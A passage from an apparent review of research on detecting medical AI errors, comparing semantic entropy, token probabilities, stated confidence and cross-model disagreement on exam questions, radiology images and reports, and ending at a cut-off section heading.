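Developers more often use extra computation to try to prevent errors, by having the model reason in steps, check its own work or take a majority vote. Eryılmaz and colleagues tested 12 such prompting techniques. In 176 comparisons with a baseline, the techniques did significantly better in 52 and significantly worse in 54. Taking a majority vote over ten answers changed accuracy by only 0.15 points, so the disagreement among the answers, which a vote discards, was more useful than the vote.

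Comparing models might catch some of the errors that one model repeats, as Hamidieh and colleagues found on general tasks. Eryılmaz and colleagues say their own signal cannot detect confident, reproducible errors and recommend it only for deciding which answers to review.

### Token probability against stated confidence

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) compares the probability of the answer letter on multiple-choice questions with the confidence that models state. The researchers asked nine models to answer 2,522 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, and to give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each answer. The main runs date from May and June 2024, so all nine models are well behind current ones.

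Stated confidence was nearly useless. The typical figure was between 90 and 100 for every model, usually a multiple of 5. The AUROC ranged from 0.51 to 0.70, compared with 0.70 to 0.87 for token probability. The researchers also chose the best cutoff for each score:

| Model | Score | AUROC | Wrong answers missed | False alarms among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Stated confidence | 0.70 | 26% | 34% |
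| GPT-4o | Token probability | 0.87 | 13% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Stated confidence | 0.58 | 72% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Token probability | 0.84 | 10% | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 | Stated confidence | 0.52 | 91% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | Token probability | 0.70 | 37% | 34% |

GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly. In 1,000 answers, its token probability would therefore flag about 96 of the 110 wrong ones and 187 of the 890 correct ones. About a third of the flagged answers would be wrong, compared with about 2% of the unflagged ones. That is a respectable result for a method that needs no extra model calls.

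This result is probably somewhat optimistic, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose the cutoffs on the same questions they used to measure performance. GPT-4o's best cutoff also rounds to 100%, so the method depends on tiny differences between very high probabilities. The result did not hold for the weaker models on exam questions from mainland China, where token probability had an AUROC of 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. Across the nine models, both scores worked better when the model was more accurate.

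Claude and Gemini are missing from the comparison because their interfaces did not return token probabilities at the time.

### Are medical questions harder than trivia?

Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, ran the same signals on general and medical questions. They used four small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral) and 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. TriviaQA covers general knowledge, and MedicalQA consists of medical exam questions with the answer options removed, so the model has to write its own answer. These are the average AUROCs:

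| Warning score | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy from ten answers | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Probe trained on correctness | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Probe trained to predict semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Average token probability | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

All but the last score fell steadily from trivia to medicine. The models were also far less accurate in medicine, answering 17% to 23% of the MedicalQA questions correctly, compared with 52% to 72% of the trivia questions. The lower scores therefore may not mean that medicine itself makes errors harder to detect, and a stronger model might show a smaller drop. Average token probability did much worse here than single-letter probability did in Bentegeac and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different models, but averaging may also have contributed to the difference.

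Phillips and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a hospital could set a limit on wrong answers and rely on the system to stay within it. For limits between 5% and 30%, they chose cutoffs on one set of questions, then measured the actual error rate on new questions. With semantic entropy, the gap between the limit and the actual rate averaged 8 percentage points on TriviaQA, 11 on BioASQ and 41 on MedicalQA. The last figure exaggerates the danger because the researchers scored a system that refused every question, which is safe but useless, as though it had answered them all.

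The pattern in the paper's title was clearest for Qwen on trivia. Many of its answers, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of exactly zero. The correctness probe gave these answers a range of scores, and combining the probe with semantic entropy raised Qwen's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.91.

Phillips and colleagues conclude that the combination generally helps, but on medical questions, adding the probe to semantic entropy lowered the AUROC in five of the eight pairings of model and dataset. Ministral's fell from 0.77 to 0.63 on MedicalQA, while Gemma's rose from 0.70 to 0.79. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so some of these differences may be due to chance. A likely reason for the drops is that a probe needs right answers to learn from, and these models produced few on MedicalQA.

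### What a fact database and a classifier each contribute

In *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025) report that their system, CHECK, reduced hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%. CHECK combines a database of medical facts with a classifier that flags suspicious token probabilities. The reduction came entirely from the database.

The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B 15 questions about each of 100 clinical trials and varied what the model had in front of it:

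| Information supplied | Correct | Hallucinated | Neither supported nor contradicted by the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the trial | 38% | 31% | 29% |
| Full record from the public register | 78% | 3.6% | 16% |
| Curated summary of the record | 97% | 0.3% | 2% |

The improvement therefore comes from giving the model a document that contains the answer, which prevents errors but does not detect them. Most of the fall occurred when the model received the raw record, before any curation. The same Llama model wrote the summaries, answered the questions and judged the answers against the database. People checked samples of this work, but an error in a summary could still have counted as a correct answer.

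The classifier works without the database. It runs each question and answer through five open models and records the probability each model assigns to every token. It then learns which patterns accompany hallucinations, mainly spread-out probabilities and disagreement between the models. Its AUROC was 0.95 on the trial questions and MedQA, and 0.96 on descriptions of diseases, far higher than the other results on medical text.

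The classifier may not do so well on a model's ordinary mistakes. Its correct examples were mostly answers written with the summary and its hallucinated ones were mostly answers written with only the title, so it may have partly learned to recognise answers written with little information. For the diseases, the hallucinations were synthetic. On MedQA, the task was to separate the right option from the wrong ones the examiners had supplied. For a test on simulated medical conversations, GPT-4o rewrote its own good answers as hallucinations, and the classifier judged 98.4% of the texts correctly. But GPT-4o reached 96.2% by answering, for five rewordings of the question, whether the text contained a hallucination, which suggests that the fabrications were easy to spot.

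*MedFabric* (2026) argues that medical tests of this kind generally overstate how well detectors work. Many pair true statements written by people with false ones written by a language model, so a detector can succeed by recognising the writing style. Others give the detector the exact passage that settles the question, which a hospital system would first have to find.

The most realistic test of CHECK's classifier used GPT-4o's own answers to MedQA. Among the 30% of answers with the lowest hallucination scores, more than 96% were right. In the 40% with the highest scores, accuracy was between 70% and 87%. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues then had GPT-4o answer the questions in this high-scoring group 12 times each and took the majority answer, which raised overall accuracy from 90.9% to 92.1%. They credit CHECK with a gain of 5 points, but about 3 of those points come from step-by-step reasoning,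 which their baseline didn't use.

The two parts of CHECK can also correct each other. If the classifier accepts an answer that the database contradicts, the models may all have learned the same falsehood, so CHECK sends the answer to a person.

### Clinical puzzles that produce repeated errors

Some researchers write questions to make a model repeat a mistake. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such questions for *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. In each, a familiar pattern points to the wrong answer. In one, a patient takes a blood thinner, which usually suggests a bleed in the brain, but the patient was born without a brain. About half of the questions include the option to seek more information.

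Five physicians averaged 66%, while the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52% and OpenAI's o1 scored 48%. All the models are old by current standards, and some date from 2023. The researchers asked each question 15 times and changed the patient's age by up to ten days between runs, which should make no medical difference. The models' answers agreed with each other more often than they were right, and smaller models were generally more overconfident than larger ones.

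The researchers examined the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was right in at least 11 of 15 runs on nine of these questions, and in at most 4 of 15 runs on eight. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues call these eight "confidently incorrect". The label is a little too strong, since a model could be wrong in 11 runs but spread its answers over several wrong options. High entropy would then flag the question.

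Two models shared one error, which also reflected a recurring type of reasoning. When asked what to do about a doubtful blood pressure reading from an amputated limb, o1 recommended measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff, which does not exist. DeepSeek-R1 also treated a forehead measurement as possible, so comparing the two models would not have exposed the error.

These questions are deliberately strange, so the 52% is a poor guide to how often a model would fail on ordinary patients. But they show that agreement can stay high even on a question that a model gets wrong half the time.

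### Errors that build on earlier errors

In a long answer, a model can also become consistent by building on its own mistake. If a case summary opens with an invented fever, an infection in the next sentence follows naturally. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, studied such chains in long answers to general-knowledge rather than medical questions, but the same mechanism could operate in a long clinical note.

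Chakrabarti checked the claims in each answer against the web and measured the semantic entropy of the false ones. In four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, entropy was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a chain. A plausible reason is that the model generates later claims as if the earlier one were true, which leaves little uncertainty about what comes next. There were also nearly four times as many follow-on claims as first claims (10,900 against 2,858), but that ratio depends heavily on the weakest model. It was 6 to 1 for the smallest model and about 2 to 1 for the largest.

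The comparison covers only false claims. A hospital would also need to know how the entropy of follow-on errors compares with that of true claims, because a lower score can still be high enough to trigger a flag. The finding suggests that when a detector flags one claim in a report, a reader should also distrust the sentences that depend on it, even if those sentences have low scores. Chakrabarti did not test this rule.

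Larger models started their answers with a smaller share of false claims, but that share grew more as the answers went on. On one set of questions, an estimated 63% of claims at the start of an answer were false for the smallest Qwen3 model, compared with 11% for the largest, which has 32 billion parameters. By the end, that share had risen by 14% of its initial value for the smallest model and by 153% for the largest.

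### False details planted in a case

The error can also come from the user. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, inserted a fabricated detail into clinical cases and counted how often a model elaborated on it. They found rates of 50% to 82%, depending on the model and the prompt. A prompt designed to reduce such errors lowered the average rate from 66% to 44% and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%.

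Changing the sampling temperature made no significant difference. This suggests that random sampling is not why the models accept the false detail, so repeated questioning may not expose the error. The experiment did not test any of the three signals directly.

Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, a press statement on this work, calls for tools that can spot dubious input. An ordinary anomaly detector is not an obvious candidate, because it may rate a made-up syndrome in an otherwise well-written case as no more unusual than a rare disease.

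Made-up symptoms can mislead several models at once. In *MedDialBench* (2026), language models played the doctor in conversations with a simulated patient who sometimes invented symptoms. In one case, the patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs, with fever, rigidity and confusion. The patient also falsely reported a severe headache and a sore neck, and four of the five models diagnosed meningitis. A rule that flags any disagreement would have caught this error because one model disagreed, but a majority vote would have accepted the wrong diagnosis. Meningitis was a sensible diagnosis given the reported symptoms, so the error came from the false information the models received.

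In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Forty-five of the questions mentioned something that does not exist, such as a fictitious bracket system or treatment protocol. Hallucinations appeared in 449 of 500 answers, mostly as citations that the researchers could not verify. The researchers judged that the hallucinations in 65 answers could change a patient's treatment.

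Those 65 answers clustered on the same questions. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when all the variation lies between questions and 0 when none does, was 0.83 for these errors and 0.07 for hallucinations of any kind. These figures suggest that the most dangerous errors are the ones different models are most likely to make together, although the scoring rules exaggerate the effect. An answer counted as an invented protocol only if the question contained certain kinds of fabrication, so most questions could hardly produce this error. A fairer comparison would include only questions with those kinds of fabrication.

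### Models released in 2026

Several tests from autumn 2026 use decision models, a new kind of product. A decision model takes a case and a list of permitted answers and returns a probability for each answer, without writing any text. The best known is Jev, from TypeSafe. OpenAI also offers GPT-6 Luna as a decision model.

Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, tested 13 decision models on 1,273 MedQA questions. The AUROC of the models' probabilities ranged from 0.766 to 0.901. Among answers with a probability of at least 0.90, 1.7% were wrong for Jev and 12.8% for Solar Decide Flash. A cutoff that suits one model can therefore be unsafe for another.

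From their counts, one can calculate that flagging every answer below the 0.90 cutoff would have caught 111 of GPT-6 Luna's 137 wrong answers, or 81%, and that 38% of the flagged answers would have been wrong. For Jev, the flag would have caught 90% of wrong answers, and 34% of the flagged answers would have been wrong. Both models' results are close to those from token probability with GPT-4o two years earlier, although the cutoffs and some of the questions differ.

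Repeated questioning would have caught none of GPT-6 Luna's errors, because the model returned the same answer with the same probabilities in all three runs for every question it answered. Three other decision models did the same. Agreement between the runs was 92% for the least stable model. Freyer and colleagues did not repeat the questions for the models that write text, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the highest accuracy, 96.9%.

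*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) compared 172 rheumatology questions from Spanish specialty-training exams with diagnostic cases in rheumatology. The cases were mostly published reports of rare diseases and conditions that resemble them. Each case had 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses, which included the right diagnosis in 52 cases. The table gives the results for the English versions, again with a cutoff of 0.90.

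| Model | Exam answers accepted | Share of those right | Case answers accepted | Share of those right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 170 of 172 | 100% | 23 of 52 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 127 | 100% | 22 | 95% |
| Clef | 137 | 96% | 5 | 100% |
| Jev | 132 | 98% | 13 | 85% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 138 | 96% | 15 | 73% |

Jev's probabilities matched its accuracy almost perfectly on the exam. On the cases, its average probability was 0.66, but only half of its answers were right, and its AUROC was 0.74, down from 0.92 on the exam. *Jev in Medicine* (2026), by two of the same researchers, reports an even lower AUROC for Jev on a larger set of 915 diagnostic cases, 0.645 compared with 0.768 for GPT-6 Sol.

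GPT-6 Sol is the exception to the pattern in the table, and its result is perhaps the most surprising. It writes text, and its probabilities are numbers it gives when asked, the method that failed so badly in 2024. Yet on the 52 cases they had an AUROC of 0.87, as good as GPT-6 Luna's. Stated confidence seems to have improved a great deal in the strongest models, but two small models that Madrid-García and colleagues ran on their own computer, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B, had AUROCs of only about 0.6 on the cases. Also, 23 accepted answers are too few to establish a very low error rate, because even if all of them were correct, the true accuracy could be as low as 86%.

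GPT-6 Sol also repeated many of its mistakes. It got 12 cases wrong in each of three runs, but its answer changed between runs on only six cases, so at least half of the errors in any one run were the same in all three. Asking again would not have revealed these repeated errors, whereas a cutoff of 0.90 on stated confidence would have flagged all 12 errors, along with 17 correct answers.

### From exam questions to patients' records

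Exam questions give every model the same information and have an agreed answer, so researchers can easily compare signals on thousands of cases. They also expose weaknesses. If a score based on repeated answers cannot detect a consistent error on an exam, it cannot detect one in a hospital either.

Good exam results transfer less readily, because an exam always includes the right answer among the options. Madrid-García and colleagues had 18 cases in which none of the candidate diagnoses was right. The cutoff of 0.90 would still have accepted at least one wrong answer from six of the nine model set-ups. When they added "None of the above" as an option, GPT-6 Luna chose it in four of the 18 cases and GPT-6 Sol in none. *Jev in Medicine* reports a similar result for 162 exam questions whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer". Jev chose that answer for 10.5% of them and GPT-6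 Sol for 8.6%.

Exam questions also usually include enough information to answer them, whereas a patient's record may lack the one test result needed for a diagnosis. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) measured how well various scores distinguish medical questions with missing information from clear ones. The probability of the model's chosen answer had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.63 in the published comparisons, so a model can be just as sure of an answer when essential information is missing. A probe trained to make this distinction did so nearly perfectly, but it detects unclear questions rather than wrong answers.

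The exams are almost too easy for the strongest models. GPT-6.1 Sol made about 40 errors on MedQA's 1,273 questions. According to a review by clinicians that Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues cite, up to 3% of MedQA's answers, or about 38, may be mislabelled. Many of the model's apparent errors could therefore be mistakes in the answer key, and a signal that didn't flag them would be working properly. On the rheumatology exam, GPT-6 Sol's only error was an answer that differed from a 2011–2012 key, which may no longer reflect current practice.

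Models may also have been trained on some of the test material, since MedQA is public and 60 of the 70 rheumatology cases come from published reports. A model that has memorized an answer will be confident and correct, which would make its confidence look more reliable than it would be for a new patient.

Finally, exams are marked only on the chosen option, so a model that picks the right diagnosis but invents a symptom to justify it gets full marks, although that symptom could mislead the next clinician who reads the record. Tests on records are closer to the real task. Of the four datasets in Eryılmaz and colleagues' results, only the emergency department cases came from real patients, and the AUROC on those was 0.56. Even those questions were about where patients went after the emergency department, not what was wrong with them.

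## Experiments on medical images and image reports

Exam questions give a model all its evidence in words, but with an image the model has to find the evidence itself, and it can write a plausible answer without finding any. Researchers have also tested repeated answers, stated confidence and disagreement on image questions, mostly with small samples and often with older models.

### Fifteen answers to each image question

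*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4o (May 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025), on 706 questions, each about a single image. Five hundred questions came from a public test set, VQA-Med 2019, and were split equally among the type of scan, the plane of the image, the organ and the abnormality. The other 206 asked for a diagnosis based on images from routine hospital examinations.

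Each model answered every question 15 times at a high temperature, to calculate semantic entropy, and once at a low temperature, to produce the answer to be marked. A medical student marked these answers and passed doubtful ones to two senior radiologists. The filter withheld an answer if the entropy, calculated with base-10 logarithms, exceeded a cutoff set at either 0.6 or 0.3. Without the filter, GPT-4o was right 51.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 54.8%.

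| Model | Cutoff | Questions answered | Share of those right | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 499 | 65.9% | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0.3 | 334 | 76.3% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6 | 626 | 60.4% | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3 | 499 | 68.3% | 50% | 12% |

Two of these accuracies differ from the published ones. The paper gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1 at the strict cutoff, but it also reports a gain of 13.5 points over 54.8%, which would be 68.3%. The results for the two sets of images confirm the higher figure, since 76.1% of 373 answers and 45.2% of 126 add up to 341 right answers out of 499. The same check gives 65.9% for GPT-4o at the looser cutoff, where the paper has 62.9%.

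At the strict cutoff of 0.3, the filter withheld 262 of GPT-4o's 341 wrong answers and let 79 through. For GPT-4.1, it withheld 161 of 319 and let 158 through. GPT-4.1 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-4o but gave more consistent answers, so more of its errors fell below the cutoff. A hospital that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 without changing the cutoff would have doubled the number of wrong answers that passed.

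In the two rows with 499 answered questions, the filter withheld half of the wrong answers and about a tenth of the right ones for both models, so entropy did not necessarily rank GPT-4.1's answers less well. The models needed different cutoffs to get that result, and Wienholt and colleagues recommend setting the cutoff separately for each model. But it can't be lowered much, because with 15 answers the smallest entropy above zero is 0.11, when a single answer differs from the rest. Errors repeated in every answer have an entropy of zero and still pass, as when GPT-4o wrongly called one scan a "noncontrast MRI".

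Much of the gain in accuracy came from a change in which kinds of question GPT-4o answered. Of the 334 questions it answered at the strict cutoff, 294 were about the type of scan, the plane or the organ, categories it usually got right even without the cutoff. With its accuracy in each category held constant, this change would have raised its overall accuracy from 51.7% to about 69%. The remaining 7 points came from selecting better answers within categories.

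The abnormality questions are the closest to what a clinician would ask, and most of the answers that passed the strict cutoff were wrong. GPT-4o was right on 13.6% of the 125 questions. Only 11 of its answers passed the strict cutoff, and 4 of those were right. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 12.8% to 9.7% at the strict cutoff, where 28 of the 31 answers that passed were wrong. With so few answers, the fall may be due to chance.

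On the 206 diagnostic images, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 34.5% to 45.2% at the strict cutoff. Even this may be optimistic for CT and MRI, because people had already picked the most informative slice of each scan. The method cost about $0.72 per question with GPT-4o, including $0.61 for comparing the answers with each other. Wienholt and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and do not consider these cutoffs ready for clinical use.

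### Confidence and disagreement on the same patients

A model that repeats an error may still give it a low confidence rating. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini Pro 3 on 200 patients with one of four autoimmune diseases that cause blisters in the mouth. For each patient, the models received a photograph and clinical details, but no biopsy results. They had to choose one of the four diseases and rate their confidence as low (below 50%), moderate (50% to 79%) or high.

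Claude was right on 184 patients and Gemini on 172. Gemini was better calibrated, with an average gap between probability and accuracy of 0.083, compared with 0.251 for Claude. Claude was underconfident, as 98% of its moderate-confidence answers were right. But its three confidence levels separated right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemini's, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.71 (calculated from the published counts).

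The same counts allow a comparison between stated confidence and disagreement:

| Model under test | Rule for flagging | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Low confidence | 14 of 16 | 4 | 78% |
| Claude | Gemini disagrees | 4 of 16 | 16 | 20% |
| Gemini | Low or moderate confidence | 20 of 28 | 52 | 28% |
| Gemini | Claude disagrees | 16 of 28 | 4 | 80% |

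Claude's own confidence detected its errors far better than a check by a weaker model did. For Gemini, a check by Claude caught slightly fewer errors than Gemini's own confidence did but raised far fewer false alarms.

Disagreement could not catch more errors because both models misdiagnosed the same 12 patients, mistaking linear IgA bullous dermatosis for mucous membrane pemphigoid, which can look very similar in the mouth. Claude's confidence was low for all but two of its wrong answers, so it was low for at least 10 of these 12. One model's low confidence can therefore reveal an error that both models make.

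This was a favourable test, however, because every patient had one of the four listed diseases, in equal numbers, and the researchers had excluded poor photographs. The experiment doesn't show how confident Claude would have been for a patient with a fifth disease.

Agreement between models looks more useful in an earlier study. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models*, Siam, Hossain Faruk and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 and Claude whether chest X-rays showed any of 13 findings, and accepted an answer only if the two models agreed. The paper mentions both Claude 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it is unclear which version they used.

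| Input | Cases | GPT-4 right | Claude right | Cases with agreement | Published accuracy when they agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 234 | 62.8% | 76.9% | 170 (73%) | 77.6% |
| Image and text | 50 | 84.0% | 76.0% | 46 (92%) | 91.3% |

With images alone, GPT-4's agreement was almost no help in predicting whether Claude was right. Claude was right in 77.6% of the cases where they agreed and in 48 of the 64 (75%) where they didn't. Both figures are lower than the 84% (196 of 234 cases) that always giving the more common answer would have achieved.

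The 91.3% figure is even less informative. Siam and colleagues had no real clinical notes for these patients, so they generated notes from the answer labels, with a phrase for each finding that was present or absent. The models could therefore read the right answer in the text. The counts also conflict, because the paper lists 42 cases in which both models agreed and were right, but Claude was right in only 38 of the 50 cases. At most 38 of the 46 shared answers (83%) can have been right.

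### Learning when to withhold a diagnosis

These rules all use a simple cutoff. DEGRE, a system for image classifiers, instead learns when an ensemble tends to be wrong. In *DEGRE* (2026), Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues trained three or five classifiers separately on each of twelve sets of X-ray, CT and MRI images. For each image, DEGRE averages the classifiers' probabilities and passes the highest average and the entropy of the averages to a small extra network. This network, trained on held-out images, estimates the chance that the ensemble's diagnosis is wrong, and DEGRE withholds the diagnosis if that chance is too high.

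The paper describes the second number as the classifiers' disagreement, or variance, but the formula measures neither. Suppose two classifiers each give pneumonia a probability of 50%. In another case, one is certain of pneumonia and the other is certain that the lungs are healthy. The average is 50% in both cases, so DEGRE receives identical numbers, although the classifiers disagree only in the second. When there are only two possible diagnoses, the entropy can also be calculated from the highest probability, so it adds no information.

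Nguyen Hong and colleagues judge DEGRE by the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is roughly the error rate among answered cases, averaged over every level of coverage. DEGRE reduced this area by an average of 68.2% compared with a simple confidence cutoff. The practical gain was smaller. On one set of Covid-19 X-rays with five classifiers, both methods were right on 99.7% of the images they answered, but DEGRE withheld answers on 4.3% of images, compared with 9.5% for the cutoff. On brain haemorrhage scans, DEGRE was right on 95.4% of answered images, compared with 94.8% for the cutoff, but it withheld answers on more images (7.4%, compared with 4.6%).

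For three of the image sets, the paper also sorts the withheld images by cause. It counts 17 of the 78 images DEGRE withheld as model failures, and 20 of the 98 the simple cutoff withheld, which is about one in five for both methods.

One of the largest improvements was on a set of head CT scans, but the published percentages imply that the test set had only 30 images and that the five classifiers together misdiagnosed three. DEGRE withheld two images, including one of the three misdiagnosed ones. DEGRE also cannot detect an error that all the classifiers make confidently, because its two numbers are then the same as for a confident correct diagnosis.

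### Checking the sentences of a report

A radiology report can mix right and wrong claims, so a single score for the whole report is of limited use. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) uses repeated sampling to check each sentence. A model wrote one report on a chest X-ray at a low temperature and ten more at a higher one, and GPT-4 counted how many of the ten supported each sentence of the first report. A conformal method with a 5% false-alarm target set the minimum support at six reports for the model MedVersa and four for RaDialog.

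They tested the method on 208 reports from each model:

| Model | Hallucinated sentences flagged | Share of flags that are right | Share of unflagged sentences that are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVersa | 147 of 522 (28%) | 73% | 31% |
| RaDialog | 153 of 644 (24%) | 71% | 43% |

Most of the sentences the method flagged were hallucinated, but it missed about three quarters of the hallucinated sentences. It worked best for bones and for devices such as tubes and pacemakers. For the lungs, heart and pleura (the lining around the lungs), it flagged about as many true sentences as false ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that devices and bone conditions are rarer in the training data, which may make the models less confident about them.

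The number of flags in a report was a rough measure of its quality. The 57 MedVersa reports with at least two flags averaged 4.2 hallucinated sentences, and the other 151 averaged 1.9. A radiologist who read only those 57 reports would have missed about 55% of the hallucinations.

RadFlag also tolerates some errors by design. If a sentence mentions mild enlargement of the heart and another sample mentions moderate enlargement, GPT-4 counts the sample as support. This avoids many false alarms, but a sentence with the right disease and the wrong severity will often pass. GPT-4 judged whether other samples supported each sentence, and also whether the sentence was true, by comparing it with the radiologist's report. It agreed with clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences, so its mistakes may have made RadFlag look better or worse than it is.

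*ReXTrust* (2024) describes a later detector for radiology reports that, like a probe, uses the report-writing model's internal activations instead of extra reports. Its definition of hallucination includes critical omissions as well as invented findings. RadFlag cannot flag omissions because it checks only the sentences that appear in a report.

### Comparing answers with and without the image

Ordinary semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary, not whether they depend on the image. Liao, Hu and colleagues tried to correct this in 2025 with vision-amplified semantic entropy. According to *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026), this method compares how much the answers vary for the original image and for an altered version, and gives more weight to the image's influence. For short answers, that paper proposes an alternative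 that needs less computation, with three passes through the model instead of 20 or more sampled answers and a second model to compare them.

*VIHD* (2026) hides part of the model's internal representation of the image and collects a second set of answers. It groups both sets by meaning, combines them and computes the entropy of the result. If the two sets differ, the method gives less weight to answers that appear because parts are hidden. If they are similar, it reinforces what they have in common, since a general question, such as what type of scan this is, should have the same answer either way.

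The method still misses a repeated error, such as the melanoma diagnosis made without an image, if the answer stays the same when parts of the input are hidden. A detailed finding that does not change when the evidence for it is removed would be a more direct warning. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) tests for this by comparing answers given the real image, a blank image, an image with shuffled pixels, no image, and a similar-looking image chosen to mislead.

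Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six sets of image questions when the images were missing, and that medical questions were among those where they kept the most. A detector tested on such questions may be learning to recognise when a model has guessed well from the text, which would not help with an unexpected finding in a real scan.

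In a 2026 study by Lotfinia and colleagues, four systems kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers replaced a chest X-ray with one that had the opposite label. An anomaly detector would be unlikely to flag the replacement. The repeated answer is the warning sign, but a hospital would see it only if it swapped images deliberately.

### Erasing the lesion but keeping the rest

Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, changed only the evidence for one finding instead of replacing the whole image. They used image-editing software to fill in 219 lesions, such as polyps and tumours, with something resembling the surrounding tissue. For comparison, they left the lesion intact and made an edit of the same shape elsewhere in each image. They then asked nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic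 and Google, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, whether the image showed the finding or any abnormality.

| Image | Share on which the nine models reported a finding |
|---|---|
| Plain grey image | 0% |
| Lesion-free image of a different type | 0% to 2% |
| Unedited image without a lesion | 9% to 31% |
| Image with the lesion erased | 41% to 62% |

The models correctly reported 83% to 89% of the lesions that were still present. Their similar accuracy on ordinary images did not predict how often each would report a lesion that was no longer there. Gemini 4 Argon made this error least often and Gemini 3.8 Flash most often.

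All nine models asked for a better image every time they were given a grey one, which is a much better result than Vohra's and Asadi's for missing images. Models may have improved, but the prompts also differed. Gurram and colleagues told the models they could ask for a better image and didn't describe the patient, whereas Vohra described a patient and falsely told the models that an image was attached.

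The figures for erased lesions need more caution because some erasures were incomplete. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, still saw the finding in 16 of 36 erased images. The nine models reported the finding an average of 43% of the time in the 20 images that the specialists judged free of it. This sample is small and only one specialist read each image, but incomplete erasures clearly don't explain the whole effect. Warning the models that the question might name an absent finding made little difference to Gemini 4 Argon and a modest difference to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

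It is less clear which signal would catch these errors. A basic input check would stop a grey image, but a check based on reconstruction error might not, as Woodland and colleagues found with black X-rays. An anomaly detector should let a lesion-free image pass. It might react to traces of the editing, but real hospital images would not have them.

When Gurram and colleagues kept only the 70% of answers in which three of the models stated the most confidence, the error rate fell from 11–14% to 2–6%. However, the starting rates match the models' error rates on images that contained a lesion, so the result seems to concern lesions that the models missed. It gives no evidence about lesions that they reported after erasure. The researchers also didn't repeat the questions, so the consistency of the false reports is unknown.

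Disagreement between models might catch some reports of erased polyps. When asked specifically about a polyp, the nine models each reported between 0% and 46% of 24 erased polyps. At least one model reported none, so comparing the others with it would have exposed all their reports of erased polyps, but a hospital would not have known in advance which model to choose. When asked about any abnormality, every model reported at least 36% of another 59 erased polyps.

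Gurram and colleagues also tried to prevent the error. They trained a small model, MedScope-4B, on original, erased and comparison images. It found 85% of the real lesions and reported only 9.6% of the erased ones. They then tested 270 rules for deciding its final answer, 142 of which used extra evidence such as altered copies of the image, a second model or token probabilities. None met the standard they had set in advance.

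The training did not carry over well to unedited images. On pairs of colonoscopy frames from the same patient, MedScope-4B was no better than its base model at telling frames with a polyp from frames without one. It also missed all 100 cases of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) in a separate set of X-rays. Its training had included very few examples of pneumothorax, and the correct answer to most questions that named the condition was "absent". A second version, trained on additional X-rays of pneumothorax, found 53 of the 100 cases.

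## Studies on hospital scans and patient records

Hospitals seldom know exactly what their scans should show, whereas researchers who erase a lesion from an image do. The only check on the AI may be a radiologist's report, a later test or a manual review, any of which can be wrong. Few of the hospital's patients may have the disease in question.

### Five networks that watch a haemorrhage detector

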